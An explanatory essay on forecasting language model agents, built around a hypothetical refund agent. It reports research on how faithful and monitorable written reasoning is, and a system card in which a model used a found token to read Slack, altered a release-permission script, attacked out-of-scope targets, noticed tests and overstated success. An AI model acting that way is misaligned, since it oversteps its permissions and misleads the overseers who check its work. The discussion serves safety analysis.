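# Predicting the behaviour of language model agents whose components are understood

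## The agent, its parts and what "predictable" means

A language model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions in the model's output, and feeds the results back to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists software engineering, research, robotic control and customer service among the uses of these agents.

An agent is mostly plain text and ordinary code. A person can carefully read its instructions, its tools and the code that joins them, and still may not foresee everything the agent does. Part of the difficulty comes from the language model, whose inner workings nobody can read in the same way, and part comes from the world the agent acts on. People also use the word "predictable" for at least three different properties, which causes some confusion.

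Definitions of "agent" vary too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. For forecasting, a definition based on how an agent is built, rather than what it can do, is more useful because it identifies the parts to examine.

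### What a language model does

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, software draws one of these words at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is added, "the" then has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The process repeats until the model produces a special marker for the end of the reply.

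The chance of getting "all the" is the product of the two figures, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is the most probable two-word continuation in the example, yet it turns up about one time in three. A 300-word reply takes about 300 draws.

The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

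The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Training sets these automatically. A computer runs the network over billions of words of text, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Later stages of training use examples of instructions with good replies, people's preferences between replies, and problems with checkable answers.

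The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. An instruction such as "be polite" or "never refund more than $100" is text added to the front of the input. It makes some continuations more probable and others less probable, so it is weaker than a rule in a program.

### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model turns text into text and keeps nothing between one call and the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, shows this with a bare chatbot. The user types that his shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and gets the reply that the model can't see what he is wearing. The second call contained only the second question. To fix this, the surrounding program stores the conversation and sends all of it with each call.

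The model also uses tools through text. The program adds each tool's name, what it does, and the inputs it needs to the text it sends. The model's output can then include a request, in a fixed format, that names a tool and gives its inputs. The request has no effect until the program detects it and runs the tool. The program then adds the result to the stored text and calls the model again. The model can therefore affect the world only through code that a person wrote or could at least inspect.

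Suppose an online shop has a refund agent with four tools, one each for looking up an order, checking the shop's policy, issuing a refund and writing to the customer. A customer writes that a kettle has arrived with a cracked lid.

1. The program joins the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the four tools, any notes on this customer and the customer's message into one text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model.
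2. The model's output is a request to look up the order. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $40, delivered 12 days ago.
3. The program sends the longer text to the model. This time the output is a request for the policy on faulty goods, and the policy tool returns a rule that allows refunds within 30 days.
4. On the next pass the output is a request to refund $40. The program hands it to the payment system and adds the confirmation to the text.
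5. Two more passes follow. One produces an email to the customer, which the program sends, and the other a short closing statement with no tool request in it, at which the program stops.

An agent observes, decides, acts and reads the result, then repeats these steps in what is called the agent loop. Jurafsky and Martin describe a well-known form of it called ReAct, in which the model also writes some reasoning before each action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt in Codex normally begins with the whole previous prompt, so anything that happens early in the work, including mistakes, remains part of the input to later steps.

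A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first input to the last action. The trajectory is the ordered record of the model's outputs, the actions and the tool results during that run. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a run a "trial" and uses "transcript" and "trajectory" interchangeably. It distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run is over. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, the refund agent's email to the customer is separate from the entry in the shop's payment records, and a forecast should specify which of them it concerns.

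The environment state is everything outside the agent that affects a run. For the refund agent, this includes the order database, the permissions of its payment account, the network, any faults in these, the customer, and any other program that edits the same orders.

### Which parts a person can read

A transparent component is a part of the agent whose content or rule a person can read and follow. The refund agent has these parts:

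| Part | In the refund agent | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A page of text on the task, the tone and when to pass a case to staff | Yes |
| Memory | The stored text of the current case, and a file of notes on past customers | Yes, where it is plain text |
| Tools | The code and descriptions for order lookup, policy, refund and email | Yes |
| Connecting code | The loop that builds the prompt, runs the tools and stops | Yes |
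| Written plans | Passages in the model's output such as "check the delivery date first" | Yes, once a run has produced them |
| The network's weights | Billions of numbers inside the language model | No |

The last row is marked "no" because there is no way yet to work out from a model's weights which customers will get a refund. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and print every number in it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Researchers have worked out some pieces, such as a component Jurafsky and Martin show that links the object of a sentence to its verb in one network, but these are far from giving the shop a refund rule. If the developer keeps the weights private, the shop does not even have the numbers.

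Some components marked "yes" in the table may not be transparent either. A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call, so Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter version, and Bolin notes that this version includes an encrypted item, which the user cannot read. OpenAI's server also adds its own system message to the front of the prompt, and whoever runs the agent cannot control it. Tools from an outside server can change partway through a conversation. Whether a component is transparent therefore has to be checked in the actual agent.

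Written plans are a special case because the agent produces them during the run. A person can read them as they appear or afterwards, but not before the run starts.

The weights also matter more than their single row suggests. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the surrounding program together. If the shop replaces the model with a newer one, it has a different agent, even if every readable part stays identical.

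### Three meanings of "predictable"

The claim that the refund agent is predictable could mean that it is repeatable, so the same input gives the same output. It could mean that its frequencies are known, so the shop can say how often each outcome occurs but not how a single run will go. Or it could mean that its failures are bounded, in that the shop knows in advance what kinds of failure can occur and has limited the harm they can do. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two.

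Suppose the shop has removed every source of randomness from the model, and the refund agent is perfectly repeatable. One day a customer in Japan asks for a refund on a kettle that cost 6,000 yen, roughly $40. The order tool returns the number in one field and the currency in another, the model outputs a request for a refund of 6,000 dollars, and the refund tool has no upper limit. Anyone who restores the database and sends the same message will see another $6,000 go out. The database has to be restored because the first refund changed the order record, so the input would otherwise be different. The shop does not know how often such orders will come, and nothing limits the loss. Repeatability lets the shop forecast a case it has already run, but customers rarely send the same message twice.

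Now suppose that the shop has left the randomness in, and staff have checked 10,000 past cases. They found that the agent handled 96 in 100 correctly, wrongly refused 3 and paid the wrong amount in 1. As long as next month's customers and software resemble the old ones, the manager can budget for errors. But she cannot tell what will happen to the next customer, and two people with identical cracked kettles may get different answers. She also cannot use the records to set an upper limit on the size of an error, because even if all the wrong amounts so far have been small, nothing in the code prevents a large one.

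It helps the shop to know how often the agent fails on each kind of order, as well as how often it fails overall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate cannot separate an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. If all of the refund agent's errors occur on orders paid for with gift cards, the shop can send those orders to staff, but if the same number of errors occur at random, it can't tell which orders to send.

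Bounded failure can hold when the shop knows almost nothing else about how the agent will behave. Suppose the shop installed a new model this morning and has no records of the agent's behaviour with it. The refund tool contains ordinary code that rejects any refund above the price of the order, any second refund on the same order, and any payment that would take the day's total over $2,000. The email tool can send only three standard letters. Nobody can say what the agent will do with a given message, or how often it will be wrong. It can pay a refund that the shop does not owe, refuse or underpay one that it does owe, or send the wrong letter, but it cannot pay out more than $2,000 in refunds in a day. The bound covers only what the tools restrict. If the email tool accepted free text, the agent could promise a customer free products, and the limit on refunds would not prevent it.

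Rabanser and colleagues make similar distinctions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their "consistency" is close to repeatability, and their "safety" covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how severe the results are. They add "robustness", which is whether performance holds up when conditions change. They use "predictability" more narrowly than any of the three meanings above, for whether the confidence an agent reports matches how often it succeeds. A reader who meets the word in a test report or a sales brochure needs to know which of these its author measured, because evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another. For example, a hundred identical replies to the kettle message are fair evidence of repeatability for that message, but they are no evidence of how the agent will handle the order in yen.

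Three things make such forecasts harder. The model's output varies, so the same prompt may lead to a refund in one run and a question to the customer in the next. Each tool result becomes part of later prompts, so a small early difference, such as a lookup that returns two orders instead of the usual one, can change everything after it. The agent also encounters environment states that its designers never considered, such as a payment system that pays out the refund but loses its connection before confirming it.

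## Judging what can be predicted by reading the parts

Most people who have to forecast an agent's behaviour start by reading its instructions, tools and memory file, which takes far less work than a thousand test runs. There is also a serious argument that this reading should be enough to predict most of what the agent will do.

### The case for reading

People predict one another from beliefs and desires. If a man wants coffee and believes that the café on the corner is open, he will probably walk to the corner, and nobody needs to examine his brain to say so. Philosophers call this everyday method folk psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that it works for language model agents too, because of how people build them:

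1. The agent keeps files of plain sentences that play the part of beliefs, desires, plans and observations.
2. The program around the model gives the sentences these roles. It feeds the goals and memories to the model, the model produces a plan from them, and the plan steers the actions.
3. A person who reads the files therefore knows what the agent is working towards and on what information, and can predict it much as she would predict a colleague.

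The argument does not require the agent to have real beliefs, only to behave as though it had them.

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is an agent with a written backstory and a growing file of memories, which the model uses to write a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. He spends the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances. Anyone who had read his goal that morning could have guessed the outline of his day.

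Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more of it. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. By contrast, you can tell a language agent to "try to win the race", and its language model uses common sense to interpret the instruction.

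They concede that nobody can interpret the processing inside the model. They reply that human planning also rests on connections between neurons that no one can read, yet we still explain people's actions by their reasons.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that one unreadable part makes a whole system unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for agents. We have decades of practice with other people, whose brains are like ours, so we know roughly how often someone who promises to call tomorrow will call. For an agent, somebody has to measure how often it does what it says it will do. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related difficulty, that a person plans with beliefs stored in her brain as well as those she writes down, while a language agent has only the written ones. For forecasting, I think the problem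 is the opposite. The model's weights also hold a great deal of information, such as what an ordinary refund looks like, that doesn't appear in the memory file.

The argument therefore depends on the written plan really driving the action, and on the model adding no strong tendencies of its own.

### Whether the written plan drives the action

Poker is a good test because the right move follows from a few numbers. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) filled every seat of a simulated Texas Hold'em table with language model agents and had some of them write their reasoning, then a line with their decision, then the move itself. The move differed from the decision line in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", had given a rate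 of 22–26%, mainly because the reasoning mentions several possible moves before settling on one.

The step from the reasoning to the decision was much weaker. In one run, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, and the rule for comparing them. In a typical failure, it wrote 0.42 and 0.167, correctly restated that it should raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but then called on the grounds that the hand was "marginal". Haiku made 218 mistakes of this kind in 1,928 decisions, a third of the errors that Wang could classify. All but one were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, only 8% of the classifiable errors were of this kind.

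A person who reads the decision line can predict the next move very well, but only about a second ahead. Someone who read only the rule, a week earlier, would predict it less well. The refund agent could likewise write that the kettle arrived 12 days ago, that the limit is 30 days, and that it had better ask for a photograph first. Past records would help the person who read only the rule, because a consistent lean towards caution is predictable even though it isn't written in the instructions.

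An agent's written reasoning could also match its action because the same hidden processing produced both, without the text influencing the action. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that agents' plans may be plausible justifications that do not determine the outcome. One way to check is to swap the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with two small open-weight models and pairs of histories in which a file was either locked or unlocked. When the reasoning contradicted the history, the action followed the reasoning. But when the researchers edited only the reasoning's explicit statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair, so the models seem to have acted on the conclusion and plan in the text rather than on each fact in it.

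*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found the same effect in simple grid worlds, where transplanting the reasoning from another decision also transferred that decision's action. This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, at least in small settings. However, changes in individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which action the agent favoured, and some failures arose although the agent had the information it needed. This weakens their case, because belief-desire prediction depends on the link between what the agent has recorded and what it does.

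In longer work, there may also be no single plan to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logged actions and final reports in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. Of the 5,475 sessions with any tool use, fewer than half contained a plan that the paper's method could extract. Where an agent had produced both a task list and a prose plan, the two overlapped poorly, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 is full agreement. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plan came after the agent had read the code, and covered the next few steps.

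The final reports covered even less, mentioning only about one action in eleven. The further the work departed from the original plan, the more closely the reports matched that plan, so a manager who relies on them will tend to overestimate how well her agent's plans predict its work. The log of tool calls is a better record because the surrounding program writes it, rather than the agent.

### What written reasoning leaves out

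Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. In the usual version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they add a line before a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours a certain option, which is either wrong or random. They then take the cases where the model switches to that option and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The paper argues that this test is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Results also vary by model and task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though the comparison covered only one type of hint on one set of questions.

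Monitorability is more useful for forecasting, because everything an agent's reasoning states can be honest while the reasoning still omits information the reader needs. Reasoning is monitorable if someone who reads it can work out what the agent is doing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 and then the company's most capable widely available model, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra carried out tasks while a second model saw its reasoning, its actions or both, and answered questions about what it had done. Astra was not asked to hide anything, but at most reasoning lengths its reasoning helped the second model less than Sol's did. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning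 was longer.

It did not close in two of the test environments, one involving destructive actions and the other a patient's opinion in a health question. In both, OpenAI's change shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that change. Turpin and colleagues had found that models could be swayed by a remark in the prompt without mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied in 2023 that agents would not receive biased prompts and that GPT-4 no longer showed the effect when they tried it. But customers often write biased prompts ("I'm sure your policy covers this"), and Astra, a much newer model, shows something similar.

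The second model still did considerably better with access to the reasoning than with access to the actions alone. Astra's actions and final answers were easier to interpret than Sol's, and in the patient-opinion test its final answers acknowledged the influence more often. OpenAI also rates Astra as better behaved overall. However, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, so agents may do more without writing a plan that can be read.

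Reading a full and honest account of the relevant rule may not be enough to predict that the agent will follow it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult, simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it appeared to have internet access. In a set of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra considered what was in scope every time in its reasoning, but still often attacked targets outside that scope. It also frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how far these results apply to real systems.

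This kind of evidence may become scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

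### Agents that learn from rewards

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a model with its own goals might work them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know how its answers would affect what the agent does.

That assumption no longer holds. The refund agent's prompt describes four tools and a format for using them, which gives the model clear notice of its situation. Current models also write a good deal about their own situation. When OpenAI re-ran past internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of its Astra samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

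The contrast between language model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning has mostly gone too. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, including on tool use. The example of the boat in the lagoon is relevant again, because rewards in training may instil a tendency that nobody wrote into the agent's instructions, such as finishing the task even when something is in the way.

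Some behaviour in OpenAI's coding simulation would fit this. One user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, which someone who had read only the request would not have predicted. Another user asked for an urgent release from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered the script that permitted releases only from the main branch. These cases do not prove that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, and they were rare. Out of 54,218 tasks, 34 were flagged at this severity or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Milder flags, for problems such as overstated success, were on 13.62% of tasks.

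A fair amount of the original argument still holds. Plain-language instructions have a large effect on behaviour. In the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A forecaster should check whether the instructions cover the case in question, but should not treat a prohibition as a guarantee. The weights also stay fixed while the agent works, so anything it carries from one call to the next has to pass through stored text or the outside world, where a person can look for it unless the provider has encrypted it.

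The written goal is not the only thing that drives the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were already cautious about strange situations. They imagine an agent running a deep-sea mining vessel that meets an unknown, intelligent form of life, and they accept that it might dangerously carry on mining. They expect it would at least leave readable reasons for doing so. Those reasons would help an investigator afterwards, but a forecaster would need them before the vessel left port.

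### The case against treating them as normal agents

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, reject the comparison with ordinary agents because of four properties of the language model. Two are statelessness, which means that the model has no memory between calls, and stochasticity, which means that it chooses tokens at random. The third is semantic sensitivity, which means that a small change in wording can lead to a large change in output. The fourth is linguistic intermediation, which means that the model deals with objects only through descriptions of them in tokens.

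Memory, tools and planning modules help, but Perrier and Bennett think these additions can't remove the underlying problems. The model's next output can depart from what the memory file records. Tools with strict input formats make behaviour more orderly and leave a useful log, but the model still chooses which tool to request. A single contradictory statement can disrupt a written plan. So, on their view, a forecaster may have no stable thing to attribute the beliefs and desires to.

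They answer two objections. The first is that people and companies are inconsistent too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, and a company persists through stable legal practices, whereas a change of wording may alter the agent itself. The second is that only performance matters. They reply that this may be true for low-stakes work but is a risky assumption for complex plans with serious consequences. They also conjecture that a more rigid system is more consistent but less versatile.

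Perrier and Bennett's argument is a useful corrective to Smallville, but it undermines only one method of prediction, the one that treats the agent as a person with steady aims. Something can be predictable without having beliefs or a lasting identity. A die has neither, and its frequencies are well known. Similarly, the refund agent could fail every test of being a normal agent and still pay the right amount in 96 cases out of 100. Perrier and Bennett offer arguments rather than new measurements of how often the instability they describe matters, and they call for measurement before, during and after deployment.

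### Why understanding every part may not be enough

Even if all these problems disappeared and someone could read the model's weights as easily as the refund policy, she might still be unable to predict the agent's behaviour. Very simple systems show why.

Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1−x). Then do the same to the result, and keep going. This rule is called the logistic map, and there is nothing hidden in it. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. Starting from 0.3001, it gives 0.84016. The two sequences then develop as follows:

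| Step | From 0.3 | From 0.3001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 | 0.0065 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 | 0.034 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 | 0.95 |

The gap shrinks at some steps and jumps at others, but on average it doubles each step. This is because the rule turns x = sin²θ into sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. Doubling 0.0001 twelve times gives 0.41, which matches the table. After that, the gap is as large as the range allows, and you can infer almost nothing about one sequence from the other. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only about 3.3 steps.

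The logistic map shows only that a forecast of a path can be useless even when we know the rule completely and the starting point almost completely. An agent differs from the map in that its text changes in whole tokens and it can recover from a mistake, for example by finding the right order after looking up the wrong one. Whether runs of real agents diverge or come back together needs to be measured.

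It also shows that other forecasts may still be accurate. The sequence's path is unpredictable in practice, but its range and the share of time it spends in each part of that range are known exactly. It stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting point it spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9.

The difficulty in predicting the logistic map is knowing its starting value precisely enough. Given the exact value, we can use the angle formula to calculate step 1,000 without calculating the 999 steps before it. Some rules seem to allow no such shortcut, so the quickest way to find out what the system does is to run it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

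Wolfram's best-known example of irreducibility, Rule 30, works on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that value. A single 1 in a row of zeros becomes 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues with no evident pattern. But irreducibility is hard to prove, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing Rule 30's middle column.

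None of this shows that a particular agent is irreducible in the respects its owner cares about. The shop doesn't need to know every word of an email to know that the agent cannot send a fifth kind of tool request. Where no shortcut exists, the shop can run the agent on test cases and observe what it does. But a run also depends on the customer and the payment system, which the shop can't run in advance.

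Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will ever output an order for a $6,000 refund. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation, discards the result, and then outputs the order. The new program outputs the order if and only if P eventually finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

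Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a particular agent, although people sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can. The theorem covers all programs at once, with no limit on their memory or running time. A refund tool with a three-line check on the amount is one program, and a competent reader can verify it quickly. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as many practical ones do. An agent with a maximum number of steps and a maximum prompt length is finite, so in principle someone could examine every case. In practice there are far too many cases, which is a separate problem from Rice's theorem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens.

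### Accidents from parts that work as designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar conclusion by studying industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are prone to accidents because of how their parts fit together, even when each part and each operator is reasonably good. Such systems have complex interactions, so failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event quickly follows another, with little chance to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

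One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which involved valves, lights and pumps that engineers understood well. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, worried about too much water in the system, cut back the emergency supply.

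The refund agent can have a similar accident. The payment system pays $40 but loses its connection before confirming, so the refund tool reports an error, as its code requires. The agent retries after the error, as instructed. The refund tool rejects second refunds on the same order, but it checks an order record that updates only at night, so the second refund goes through and the customer gets $80. Each rule is sensible and easy to read, and a reviewer could approve each one separately. If the shop held payments until the evening, which would loosen the coupling, a member of staff could catch the duplicate.

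Perrow's account has limits as a forecasting tool. Complexity and coupling are hard to measure and do not give a probability. Other researchers have pointed to organisations such as aircraft carriers that run complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents, thanks to training, redundancy and constant checking. Someone reading an agent's parts still needs to follow a fault through several of them together, because reading each one in isolation would miss the double refund.

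### What reading settles for the refund agent

Reading the parts works best for questions about ordinary code, especially where a designer has made an action impossible, and worst for questions that depend on which text the model will produce. The table assumes that the shop has checked for components that the provider or an outside server can change.

| Question | Does reading the parts settle it? | Reason |
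|---|---|---|
| Which tools can the agent use? | Yes | The connecting code contains the list |
| Can it delete an order? | Yes | No tool does this, provided that the four tools accept only their intended inputs |
| Can a single refund exceed the recorded price? | Yes, if the refund tool checks the amount | The check runs whatever the model's output is, but it relies on the record being right |
| When must a run stop? | Yes, if the loop has a step limit | The limit is ordinary code |
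| Will the next action match a decision just written? | Mostly | Mismatches were under 2% in Wang's poker test, but the reader gets little notice |
| Will the agent follow its first plan to the end? | No | Plans change as results arrive, and many runs have no clear plan |
| Will it refund this customer's cracked kettle? | No | The instructions make a refund likely, but the model's output varies |
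| How often will it refuse a refund that the shop owes? | No | This takes records or repeated tests |
| What will it do after a payment error? | Partly | The code fixes the error message, but not the model's next request |
| Will it behave the same with a newer model? | No | The readable parts are identical, but the weights are different |

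## Finding and removing randomness in the model's output

Developers deliberately introduce some of the variation in a model's output. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic and remains even at temperature zero. Engineers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove nearly all of it if they accept slower output, but customers of a hosted service usually can't.

### How temperature and seeds work

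For every possible next token, the model computes a score, z, which can be any number. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order and the policy, and only three tokens are possible. One begins a refund request, one begins a question to the customer, and one begins a refusal. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

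| The token begins | Score | exp(z/T) at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/T) at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a refund request | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 54.598 | 0.867 |
| a question | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 7.389 | 0.117 |
| a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, so the top token becomes more probable. The agent would still refuse about one in 63 such customers. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate. If the refusal had the highest score, every customer in this position would get a refusal.

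Two related settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and T at 1, the first two tokens in the table have a combined probability of 0.910, so the software discards the refusal and rescales the other two to 0.731 and 0.269.

A draw of 0.70 falls between 0.665 and 0.910, so it selects the question. The computer makes the draw using a formula that produces random-looking numbers. The formula starts from a seed, and the same seed produces the same series of numbers, so fixing the seed should make even a high-temperature reply repeatable.

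That works only if the probabilities are also the same each time. A draw of 0.6652 selects the refund if the refund's probability is 0.6653, but the question if it is 0.6651. The usual drawing routine can also give different results when the server handles several requests together. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a replacement routine for SGLang, a program that serves open-weight models. The new routine calculates a random-looking adjustment to each score from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token if the scores are also the same.

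A fixed seed can mislead someone who wants to know how often an agent refuses. A thousand identical replies with the seed set to 42 amount to a single draw, so the seed has to vary between runs.

### Models that do not accept a temperature

Many current reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. A user on OpenAI's developer forum requested 0.1 and got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1 (*Temperature in GPT-5 models*). According to a user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is switched off. APIYI, a reseller, tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it also rejects the temperature setting. This test is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI, but its result is consistent with the other reports.

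Google's service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and will return an error for them in future model generations. According to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the same three settings, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5. For a forecaster, a service that ignores a setting is worse than one that rejects it, because a developer can write "temperature 0" in her code and never find out that it has no effect.

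One reason for the change may be that temperatures below 1.0 can cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning, as Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns. Google suggests putting explicit rules in the instructions instead, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests a fixed reasoning level and a strict output format. These can make the outputs more alike, but they don't make the sampling deterministic.

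### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where nothing is sampled at random and the output should be the same each time.

Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Language models commonly use a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

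The order depends on the kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the GPU. Most language models run on GPUs, which are chips with many cores that work at the same time. When there are plenty of sums to do, a kernel can give each core a whole sum. When there are only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

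The number of sums depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server is processing together. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so the same message can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

Usually this makes no difference to the text, because the top token is well ahead, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Under one set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the most probable token is always chosen, however small its lead, so the two texts diverged. Every later token then depends on a different text, and in an agent those tokens can include the next tool request.

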